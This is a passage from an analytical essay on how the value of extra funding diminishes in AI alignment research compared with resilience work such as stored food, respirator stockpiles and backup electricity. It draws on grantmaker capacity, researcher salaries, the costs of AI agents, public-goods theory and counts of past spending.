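A backlog of good proposals would also make returns look better in the first year of expansion. With about one investigator, the team must have passed over some good proposals, and two new colleagues could fund those first. Returns would look constant until the backlog was gone and then fall. The years after 2025 are therefore a better test of whether returns hold up. They are also a harder test, because Coefficient Giving's wider AI safety portfolio was on track in 2026 to reach about six times its 2024 size.

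### Five organisations with room for $10 million

Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars in grants are usually delayed by another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this puzzling. He could immediately name five organisations that could each put an extra $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous AI behaviour; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Fund moves millions of dollars after part-time assessors look into such organisations for a month or two. Alexander argued that if this quick method works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it too, and that if it doesn't, the Fund should stop.

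Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap:

- It wants money from other funders, so that it doesn't depend on one.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
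- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and the funder can't recheck every organisation every few months.
- It is waiting in a queue because no grantmaker has time to assess it.

Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation that wants independence is short of other donors, whose dollars may be worth more to it than Coefficient Giving's. Rejecting an organisation below the standard reflects ordinary diminishing returns, because the funder expects to find a better use for the money later. This also answers Alexander's dilemma, since a quick grant can do some good and still fall short of a stricter funder's standard. If most of these organisations are in the queue, money is still highly valuable to them and a donor who can assess them quickly should give now, but if most fall below the standard, returns have already diminished. Another commenter suggested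 that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applies to each applicant, which would help show how common each one is.

The five funding gaps on Alexander's list, at $10 million each, add up to $50 million, about 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work in 2026. The list shows that a donor with a few million dollars needn't wait for new grantmakers, but it doesn't show that the field could use another billion dollars.

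Abramovitch questioned whether grantmakers are scarce. If about 1,400 people work in AI safety and 50 assess grants, there are 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten people each. Many of their grants are renewals that need little review, and some of the 1,400 work at companies or in government and need no grants. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that counting people already in the field is the wrong comparison, because much of the job is bringing in new people. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and suggested that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

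In the formula above, Abramovitch is right if P is the smallest term, and Muehlhauser is right if G is. Aaron Scher, another commenter, made a similar point by laying out four cases, in which money and strong applicants are each either plentiful or scarce. Scher thinks the field has plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers help only if active grantmaking works, and Scher hadn't seen evidence to justify confidence that it does. Muehlhauser reports strong success with it, much of it in finding founders outside the funder's network, and says that grantmakers who spend more time searching can find more of them. If so, hiring grantmakers raises P as well as G. The Theorem grant is one published example, but a convincing case would need many more, including failures.

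The new grantmakers on Muehlhauser's team will probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, so the shortage mainly affects new organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method suggests that funders can give more to existing organisations with much less staff time, until those organisations reach the limit on their own growth. A donor who can't hire staff therefore has better options among existing organisations than Muehlhauser's account of unspent millions implies.

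### A limit that depends on the hiring standard

Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline in May 2026 because it had too few applications. It later told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500, according to an email that one of them posted. Both can be true if very few of the 1,500 met the funder's standard, but then the shortage depends partly on how high that standard is. Muehlhauser says that too few candidates meet the standard in many rounds, and that the funder keeps it high partly because managers' time is scarce. Mendel adds that a much lower standard could do diffuse harm over the long term, but concedes that the funder may be making the wrong trade-off.

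A funder that can't find a strong grantmaker can hire a weaker one or hold the money until next year. The weaker one's grants might do 70 percent as much good per dollar. Waiting is then better if a year's delay lowers the value of the money by 20 percent, but hiring is better if it lowers the value by half. This assumes that a strong grantmaker will be available next year. If the money has to wait three years, even a 20 percent yearly loss leaves only 51 percent of its value. However, a poor grantmaker could also fund harmful projects and take up a manager's time. People who expect powerful AI within a few years should accept a lower hiring standard than people who expect it in twenty, so they should see the shortage of good grantmakers as less of a hard limit.

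Coefficient Giving has loosened this limit without waiting for new staff. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions let the same team move much more money, but the team may miss problems that a longer investigation would have found. Coefficient Giving still calls staff time the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that more grantmakers would soon run into the shortage of researchers and founders.

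### More work or higher salaries

If suitable researchers are scarce, extra money may raise their pay without increasing their number. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries to compete for talent.

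At $400,000 per researcher a year, Resolution's grant would pay for 400 researcher-years, such as 100 people for four years, a large addition to a technical field of about 600 people in 2025. At $800,000, it would pay for only 50 people for four years. Whether the higher salary is wasteful depends on how many people it attracts.

Let ε be the percentage by which the number of suitable researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. If everyone receives the same pay and the whole budget goes to salaries, the number of researchers is proportional to the budget raised to the power ε/(1+ε). When benefit is proportional to the number of researchers,

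η = 1/(1+ε)

for any ε above zero. The table shows what happens when the field's budget doubles.

| ε | Extra researchers | Rise in pay | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | extra money adds nothing |
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 0.25 |

On the capacity view, ε is large while suitable people are easy to find and near zero once they aren't. η approaches 1 as ε approaches zero, so logarithmic returns are close to the bottom of the useful range.

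Where recruits come from matters as much as how many there are. A researcher who moves to Resolution from another alignment group adds to the field only if the work there is better. Someone who would otherwise have made AI systems more capable may be worth more than an ordinary recruit. Tsimerman's institute looks outside the existing pool of alignment researchers, so its money is less likely to start a bidding war. Higher pay can also keep people from leaving alignment research, which a count of new hires wouldn't include.

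The research group Epoch AI offers a partial check on this view. It plans to roughly triple its capacity with the help of a three-year, $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than double what that funder gave it over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving's yearly support is therefore at least 2.7 times the earlier average. Planned capacity grows by about the same factor as this minimum, so most of the money could well be buying more work. But the added capacity is still only planned, and Epoch AI tracks the progress of AI, which may be easier to staff than alignment research.

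### Paying for AI labour

Alignment groups can also spend money on AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision. Groups can start using them without waiting for a visa or a manager's approval. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported just over $600 for mid-August. This roughly fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

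At $2,400 a day, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million of AI in a year of 250 working days, or $876 million if they used it every day. The figure for a group like OpenAI's would be higher, because the heaviest users spend far more than the median. Each researcher would use at least $600,000 a year, more than the $400,000 assumed above for employing one. Redwood's $35 million a year could employ about 88 people at $400,000 each, but only 35 if each also used AI at OpenAI's rate. In dollars alone, the amount alignment research can use has risen greatly, and another doubling of AI use would raise it again within weeks.

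A group can spend money without producing value, for example by running many agents on experiments that teach it nothing. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, but that figure includes failed runs.

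A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a rough idea of what this labour is worth. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team for three months with frontier agents. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, the agents add two-thirds of a person's work for each remaining researcher. If agents cost $2,400 a day per researcher, a full researcher's worth of work costs $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year. A dollar spent on agents therefore buys about 44 percent as much work as a dollar spent hiring someone at $400,000. On these numbers, the marginal value of funding falls by a little over half when the field runs out of people to hire, rather than to almost nothing. The estimate combines a hypothetical trade with list prices, and the survey covers a company that builds AI, so the right figure for an alignment group could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

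It also gives an average. The value of agents must level off if some of the work still needs people. If choosing questions and checking results make up a quarter of a project, and only people can do them, even instant and free agents can't make the project go more than four times as fast. People interviewed at OpenAI complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". Humans supplied the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's Codex agent helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage. The share of work that needs people is probably falling, though nobody knows how far it will fall in alignment research.

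When AI produces more research, people can have more to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can at least agree on what counts as an error. In alignment research, an agent that trains a detector for deceptive answers can measure its accuracy on known examples, but researchers mainly need to know whether the detector will still work on a more capable model that nobody has built. Alignment groups that buy more AI labour will need more people who can judge such questions, and the field already has too few of them.

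The same agents also speed up the work that makes alignment urgent. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, and progress on less clearly defined research may be slower. If AI labour doubles the yearly output of alignment research but halves the time until the systems that need it arrive, the field will have done no more work by then than it would have without the agents.

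## Why resilience spending may follow a different curve

Alignment research funding mostly pays for people's time and computing power. Resilience funding also buys masks, grain and backup equipment, which factories and farms can supply without years of specialist training. Funders also use "resilience" broadly, so a single returns curve is unlikely to fit everything it covers. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, for example, Zaremba sets out the OpenAI Foundation's plans for protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical countermeasures and cyberdefence, alongside work on AI model safety that overlaps with alignment research.

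### Plans, stockpiles and thresholds

Planning is cheap, and most of its value comes early. Denkenberger and colleagues would start by preparing to use mass and social media in a catastrophe, so that the right people hear about resilient foods. They think that if national leaders knew about these foods and produced them domestically, without trade, civilisation would have a significantly better chance of surviving, at very low cost. But once every government has a workable plan, another plan adds little. Pilots come next, at roughly $1 million to $20 million each. Returns from a single pilot come in one step, but returns from a $100 million programme of ten pilots look more like a smooth curve.

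Storing food costs far more. Five years of grain for one person weighs about 1.1 tonnes, so at $300 a tonne, grain for eight billion people would cost about $2.6 trillion, excluding warehouses. The cost per person is roughly constant for a small stock, but buying this much grain would raise prices. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that storing five to ten years of food quickly would leave millions more people malnourished.

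The benefit of stored food depends on how people share it. The world holds about half a year's supply. Over five years without a harvest, that would keep a tenth of people alive if they got all of it, but nobody if everyone ate equal shares. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of those who survived a war would die. The estimate assumes trade at a single global price and no aid. If the food goes to those who can pay, each extra tonne saves about the same number of lives, so the curve is a straight line. Under equal sharing, the stock saves almost nobody until it can last to the next good harvest.

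Respirators are a clearer example of the straight line. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the number of essential US workers at about 50 million and the price of a reusable respirator at $20 to $40. Covering all of them would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and the ten-millionth respirator would cost about as much as the first. Filters last about five years and facepieces often last ten, so renewing the stock would cost about $3 per worker per year.

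Protecting the last workers costs more per person because some can't wear the standard reusable respirator. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) cites a recommendation that a tenth of the stockpile should be powered respirators, which blow filtered air and can accommodate beards and headwear. According to the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019), these cost $500 to $800 each, compared with $25 to $50 for the standard kind. At the midpoints of those prices, protecting the last tenth of workers costs nearly twice as much as protecting the first nine-tenths.

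The benefit per person can vary even when the cost per person is constant. Walker and colleagues recommend a first purchase of 200,000 respirators, for about $10 million, to protect the hospital workers most at risk. If each of these prevents five times as much harm as a respirator for an average essential worker, marginal value falls by 80 percent after the first $10 million and then stays level for more than a billion dollars. On a logarithmic curve fitted to the first purchase, marginal value would fall a further hundredfold over that range.

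Planning can also change how much protection each dollar of stockpile spending buys. For health workers serving a million people, the National Academies put the yearly cost at $512,000 to $1 million for disposable respirators that staff change after every patient, and at $74,000 to $127,000 for reusable ones. An inexpensive study that persuades a government to buy reusable respirators could let each later dollar buy about seven times as much protection.

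Some systems need a minimum number of workers. The Latecomer's *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection* suggests asking how likely each sector is to fail if 20, 50 or 70 percent of its workers stay away. Suppose a water utility needs 600 of its 1,000 workers, but only 400 would come in unprotected during a severe pandemic. If each respirator brings back one worker, the water supply is restored only with the 200th. Each respirator also protects its wearer, so the total benefit rises in a straight line with a jump at the 200th. Across thousands of utilities with different minimums, the jumps add up to an S-shaped curve.

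A donor may face a different curve from the government that buys the stock. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a one-person campaign of two to three years for a national stockpile. If the campaign cost $1 million and had a 5 percent chance of winning $1.5 billion, each donated dollar would buy $75 of respirators in expectation. A second campaign aimed at the same government would add much less, so the donor's returns could fall steeply while the government's returns stayed constant. The 5 percent may be generous, because people at Walker and colleagues' meeting said experts had been discussing the need for more reusable respirators for over two decades.

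### Hiring people who already have the skills

Denkenberger and colleagues argue that work on resilient foods can use money quickly because the experts it needs already work in other fields. For example, a funder could invite proposals from biofuel specialists, who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar. Companies already make protein for fish feed from gas-fed bacteria, and a funder could pay for plans to switch their factories to human food in a disaster. Since a nuclear war could happen at any time, Denkenberger and colleagues would spend most of the roughly $100 million within a few years, and a smaller amount afterwards to stay prepared.

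Contracting increases the number of suitable researchers, but someone still has to choose the questions, judge the bids and turn the results into a plan. Biosecurity already shows signs of this limit. In August 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs training programmes for research leaders, reported that fewer than 200 people worldwide work full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. Funders expect to direct hundreds of millions of dollars to biosecurity over the coming years, and plausibly billions. Renaissance Philanthropy expects a lack of people with credible plans for spending that money to become the main constraint.

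If funders gave $500 million in one year to those 200 people alone, each would have to spend $2.5 million, about six times the $400,000 assumed earlier for an alignment researcher. Buying equipment eases the problem, since $300 million of that money could buy six million respirators at $50 each, which takes purchasing staff more than scientists. Research leaders can also direct far more than their own salaries. Renaissance Philanthropy's next programme will train 10 to 14 people, and if 12 of them each designed a $20 million project, they could spend $240 million. Some alumni of earlier programmes, in other fields, have run research challenges worth €40 million. Others are together raising a little over $20 million, so a graduate's project may be much smaller than $20 million.

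In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals for stockpiling protective equipment and for fellowships and other ways to bring people into the field. That suggests it doesn't expect contractors alone to supply the people needed. The case for rapid spending is strongest where a funder can specify what it wants, such as a fermentation process with a target cost per kilogram. The case is weaker where the work is deciding which foods, masks or air filters a country should rely on, because that takes the same kind of scarce judgement as alignment grantmaking.

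### Best efforts and weakest links

Economists distinguish public goods by how contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) contrasts the usual case, where contributions add up, with goods that depend only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city's defences, whose strength may depend on the total work put into a wall, on the height of its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

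A process for making food from wood is a best-effort good because everyone can copy the cheapest version once someone finds it. A reliable alignment method is also a best-effort good if its inventors share it. Suppose the quality of each attempt follows an exponential distribution, in which better results become steadily rarer. The best of n attempts is then expected to be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times as good as the average attempt. The best of a hundred attempts is about 5.2 times as good, and each further doubling of attempts adds about 0.69 times the average quality. Returns to research in either field are therefore nearly logarithmic, though marginal returns would fall more slowly under a heavier-tailed distribution.

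Essential services are closer to a weakest-link good. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that sectors depend on one another, so one failure could spread. If electricity, water and food distribution each need $100 million to keep running, and each fails without the others, spending $200 million on two of them achieves nothing, and the last $100 million delivers the whole benefit. Alignment has weak links too, since a safe method may not help if one powerful developer doesn't use it.

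Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributors underfund weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and underfund best-effort goods more. A contributor gains nothing by leaving the weakest link to someone else, but can easily wait for another person's best effort. This would make research in both fields more neglected than its value warrants. However, the theory describes what many separate contributors choose to give, so it can help a single funder guess what others will leave undone but doesn't give the slope of either field's curve.

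The weakest-link analogy also fails when people can protect themselves separately. On Hirshleifer's imaginary island, each resident builds part of a sea wall, and the lowest part determines whether everyone floods. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a resident can wall off their own land instead. If two people share a square island, separate protection takes five side-lengths of wall and a joint wall takes four, so cooperation saves wall but isn't essential. Likewise, a hospital can buy respirators for its own staff whatever other hospitals do, though it would struggle to generate its own electricity for six months.

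An attacker who looks for the weakest link makes defence much more expensive. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models a defender with budget X who must hold n equally exposed targets against an attacker with budget Y. The defender's chance of success is X/(2nY) while X is below nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) above it. With 20 targets and an attacker who has $10 million, the chance is 25 percent at $100 million, 50 percent at $200 million and 75 percent at $400 million. Returns are constant up to $200 million. Above that, η is 2, so doubling the budget cuts marginal value to a quarter. The model could describe cyberdefence or the deliberate release of a pathogen, but it doesn't fit volcanic eruptions, because where ash falls doesn't depend on which country has the least stored food.

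### A ceiling on security spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect its data. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. If S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm spends z, the firm's net benefit is

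[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm should keep spending until another dollar lowers its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves:

S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is, with α above zero and β at least 1. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than vL/e, or about 37 percent of the loss the firm would otherwise expect. It is often much less. If L is $400,000, v is 0.5, α is 0.00001 and β is 1, the firm expects to lose $200,000 and should spend $41,421, or about 21 percent of that.

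The limit depends on how quickly these curves bend. In the first family, η approaches β + 1 as spending grows, so it ends at 2 or more. The second family is a saturating exponential. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed other curves for which the best amount to spend reaches almost 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition allows that share to approach 100 percent as the curve becomes nearly straight.

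A respirator stockpile is close to that straight-line case. Suppose each respirator costs $50 and prevents $60 of expected loss, and nothing else would prevent that loss. An employer should buy one for every worker, spending 83 percent of the expected loss. An employer who followed the 37 percent limit would spend at most $22 per worker and leave more than half the workers unprotected.

Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presented 37 percent of expected loss as a general benchmark for company budgets. But Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and national assets. They also assumed that security spending has no fixed costs and can be increased by any amount, which rules out pilot plants and minimum staffing levels. Their limit applies to total spending, so it doesn't show which field should get the next dollar. It would also be too high to constrain philanthropy. With Jones's cautious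 values of a 1 percent risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the expected loss is 1.8 years of everyone's consumption, and 37 percent of that is about eight months' worth.

In the second family, the most vulnerable system may be a poor place to spend. With the same L and α, a firm should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Halving the chance of a successful attack costs 6.6 times as much when that chance starts at 90 percent as when it starts at 50 percent.

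### When prevention and resilience must both fail

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies similar reasoning to three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction from a given risk is c × g × e, the product of its chances of getting past prevention, response and resilience. Halving any of the three halves the total, so a funder should look for the layer where halving costs least. A catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and very hard to lower. The money should therefore go to deflecting asteroids (prevention) and securing food (resilience).

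Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how each chance falls with spending. Suppose that it falls as a power of spending, with x spent on prevention and y on resilience:

risk = K x^(−u) y^(−w)

An extra dollar removes a fraction u/x of the risk if it goes to prevention and w/y if it goes to resilience. The two fractions are equal when x/y = u/w, so the best budgets are proportional to the exponents u and w. Neither K nor the current strength of each layer affects the split.

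The table applies this to $400 million, of which prevention now has $380 million and resilience $20 million. The exponent for prevention is 0.3.

| Exponent for resilience | Best resilience budget | Value of resilience's next dollar relative to prevention's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $200 million | 19 |
| 0.1 | $100 million | 6.3 |
| 0.03 | $36 million | 1.9 |
| 0.003 | $4 million | 0.19 |

If the exponent is 0.1, moving $80 million to resilience would lower the risk by about 9 percent. If it is 0.003, multiplying resilience spending by a thousand would lower the risk by only 2 percent, and the next dollar would do about five times as much good in prevention as in resilience, although prevention already has 19 times as much money.

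The exponent for resilience against a hostile AI system could plausibly be near zero because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe, an agent trying to kill everyone may anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. Stored food would do little against such an agent, even if few people had worked on storing it. For nuclear winter, even a small exponent could justify more money. Denkenberger and colleagues report that one American agency was due to receive $2 billion for nonproliferation in 2021. If the exponent for resilience were only a hundredth of the exponent for prevention, a proportionate resilience budget would still be $20 million a year.

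Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend substantial, but not necessarily equal, funding for each of the three layers of defence in depth, and only when the budget is large. Denkenberger and colleagues take defence in depth to mean that equal funding is usually best. In the power-law case, that is true only if the exponents are equal.

If resilience spending has no effect below some threshold, the best way to divide a budget depends on its size. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, but resilience spending achieves nothing until it reaches $50 million, after which its chance of failure falls in proportion to (y/50)^(−0.3), with y in millions. For a funder with less than $200 million, the best plan is to spend all of it on prevention. Above $200 million, the best plan is to split the money equally, so the best resilience budget jumps from zero to $100 million at that point.

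Spending on one layer can also weaken another. If leaders believe people could eat after a nuclear war, they may keep more weapons. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate this effect from the Cold War, when research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll roughly tenfold and arsenals shrank by about 20 percent. They infer that the effect would cancel about 1 percent of a food programme's benefit, and use averages of 4 percent in the survey version and 0.4 percent in Sandberg's. These estimates are small, but they are based on a single historical episode, and the reduction in arsenals had several possible causes.

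The multiplication works only when both layers defend against the same risk. Alignment research and resilient foods mostly address different risks, so the risks add, and the value of the next dollar for each program depends on the size of the risk it addresses. Suppose the AI risk is 5 percent and the risk from food catastrophes is 0.5 percent, with spending still at $380 million on alignment research and $20 million on resilient foods, and an exponent of 0.3 for each. The next dollar for resilient foods then does 1.9 times as much good as the next dollar for alignment research, compared with 19 times if both defended against the same risk.

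## What counts as money already spent

The budgets of $380 million and $20 million in the last example are invented, and real ones are hard to determine. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value is a/S, so a funder who counts ten times too much money in a field will value the next dollar at a tenth of its true worth. The error is smaller in a model that also estimates what a whole programme would achieve. In Denkenberger and colleagues' food model, counting $10 million as already spent, instead of $1 million, lowers the next dollar's value from 21 times the average to 3.9 times.

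### The latest figures

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most other funders of AI safety are much smaller, but some government budgets that might count as resilience funding are much larger. The table gives the latest totals available in early December 2026.

| Source of money | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
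|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (forecast) |
| Longview Philanthropy: AI | under $30 million | over $60 million | about $350 million (estimate) |
| Macroscopic Ventures: AI | – | about $30 million (estimate) | $100 million (planned) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | about $35 million (estimate) | $20 million to $40 million (planned) |
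| OpenAI Foundation: all programmes | – | $41 million | $1 billion approved in eight months |
| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| ALLFED | $1 million | about $0.5 million (estimate) | – |
| OpenAI, the company: cyberdefence | – | – | $1 billion (committed) |
| US Department of Energy: electricity programmes | – | $280 million | $208 million (requested) |
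| Two US disaster assistance accounts | – | over $8.7 billion | $5 billion (House bill) |
| World Food Programme | – | – | about $6.5 billion (forecast) |

The four largest AI safety funders gave about $480 million in 2025 and may commit about $1.5 billion in 2026. Funders sometimes pass money to one another, so these totals may count some of it twice, but they probably omit more than they double-count. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, the year before Coefficient Giving doubled its own grants.

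The total also depends on how narrowly a funder defines the field. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 includes security and training new people. Its technical AI safety team, whose grants are closest to alignment research, gave more than $150 million that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Using the smaller number would more than double the estimated value of the next dollar.

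Funders commit money before it is spent. Epoch AI's $68 million grant counts in full towards one year's total but pays for three years of work. If Coefficient Giving's grants lasted two years on average, the $1 billion it commits in 2026 would pay for about $500 million of work a year. ALLFED's accounts show a similar gap. It took in $2.5 million in 2023 and spent $861,000, according to Lucidodata, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax data. The next year it took in $495,036 and spent $1,016,087, according to ProPublica's *Allfed Institute*. Unspent money hasn't used up any opportunities yet, so spending better measures how far along the curve of diminishing returns a field already is.

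ALLFED's spending then fell. At the end of 2024 it learned that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided most of its money for years, was shifting towards AI safety. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger asked for $800,000 and estimated that ALLFED needed less than 1 percent of what the effective altruism community gave to AI safety each year. ALLFED still had to halve its budget in 2025, so the table's estimate is half of its 2024 spending.

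A funder's wealth is a poor measure of a field's size. At the end of 2025, for example, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, roughly 4,000 times what it gave away that year, according to the tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its giving has since sped up. It has paid out several hundred million of the $1 billion it approved in the eight months to early December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

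### Safety work inside AI companies

The table leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety research, which is hard to measure from outside. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone doing this research might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Zaremba writes that AI companies are investing substantial resources in model safety. Both can be right, because Olson is comparing safety with the far larger sums that go into making AI systems more powerful. Diminishing returns depend on the absolute amount spent, and a tiny share of a very large budget can still be a lot of money for alignment research.

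*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead of staff. An AI model judged from the titles whether 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. These counts could show a change in a company's emphasis, but they can't give a dollar total, since companies don't publish everything and one paper may cost a hundred times as much as another.

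If 300 people work on safety at these companies and each costs $2 million a year, the total is $600 million a year. Counting all of it alongside the $1.5 billion from philanthropy would lower the marginal value of alignment funding by 29 percent. Impact List gives work inside companies a weight of 0.3, which would make the reduction 11 percent. At that weight, companies would have to spend $5 billion a year on safety to double the field's counted spending. They might spend that much if the total includes computing power, which the $2 million per person may not cover.

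A single weight for all the spending a company calls safety will be wrong for most of it, because the right weight depends on the work. Companies have commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from giving wrong or embarrassing answers, and that work may do little to prevent a catastrophe. But their researchers can also study powerful models that the companies haven't released, so some of their work may be worth more than the same work elsewhere.

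Denkenberger wants the count to cover employees' total compensation, including stock options. This can make a field seem to grow when nobody is doing any more work. Suppose a researcher holds Anthropic shares that were worth $500,000 at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. At November's valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about $2 million, ignoring dilution, even if the researcher's workload hadn't changed. Hours of work and computing power are better than share value for judging which opportunities are gone.

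### Ordinary disaster budgets

The largest sums for resilience go to ordinary emergencies. The World Food Programme wants $13 billion for 2026 and may receive about half, according to VOV World's *318 million people face crisis levels of hunger worldwide in 2026*. At that rate, it would receive more in an hour than ALLFED spends in a year. Alliance to End Hunger's *Alliance FY26 SFOPS Senate Conference Letter* (2025) gives the figures for the two American disaster accounts.

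Suppose the coefficient for alignment research is ten times that for resilient foods, and alignment receives $1.5 billion a year. If ALLFED's $0.5 million is all the money in resilient foods, the next dollar does 300 times as much good there as in alignment research. If the World Food Programme's $6.5 billion counts too, the next dollar does 43 times as much good in alignment research as in resilient foods. The next dollar does equal good in both when resilient foods have $150 million, which a funder would reach by counting 2.3 percent of the World Food Programme's money as work on resilient foods.

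A dollar already spent should count to the extent that it used up an opportunity the next dollar would otherwise have funded. Most of the World Food Programme's money buys ordinary food for people who are hungry now, which doesn't help answer how to make food without sunlight. Health spending on reusable respirators should count almost in full towards a respirator stockpile, but spending on flu vaccines should hardly count at all.

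Widening the field also changes its coefficient, a. When $6.5 billion is counted as already spent, a 1 percent increase is $65 million, which could pay for most of the food programme in the published models. A coefficient that a funder estimated for a field of $0.5 million, where a 1 percent increase is $5,000, no longer applies. If the funder revised both S and a correctly, redrawing the boundary wouldn't change the value of the next dollar. The reversal above happens because the funder changes S but not a, which is an easy mistake when the two numbers come from different sources.

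Electricity is a closer case. A budget table from the Department of Energy (2025) lists $22.5 million a year for transformer resilience and advanced components, out of $280 million for electricity programmes. One year of that funding is three-quarters of the total for the $30 million programme that Denkenberger and colleagues modelled for the loss of electricity and industry. Their programme would help people survive a long blackout, while better transformers make one less likely or shorter. Little of the $22.5 million has therefore paid for the same projects, but it may have lowered the risk that those projects address.

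OpenAI's cyberdefence money is harder to classify. The company has committed $1 billion to help operators of essential American services, partly through AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The AI tools may cost the company much less to provide than their stated price, so $1 billion could overstate the resources involved. But even if the help costs OpenAI little, a water utility that receives good protection free no longer needs a donor to buy it.

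Funders can also check a count of past spending against the projects that still lack money. *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* (JuanGarcia, 2025) lists unfunded work that includes $80,000 to plan how vital sectors could keep running in an extreme pandemic and $100,000 to grow crops in a chamber that simulates nuclear winter. About $400,000 beyond what ALLFED expected from major funders would sustain its core team and main projects for a year. The billions spent on ordinary food aid hadn't paid for these projects, which supports giving food aid a low weight in the count, though it doesn't show how much good the projects would do.

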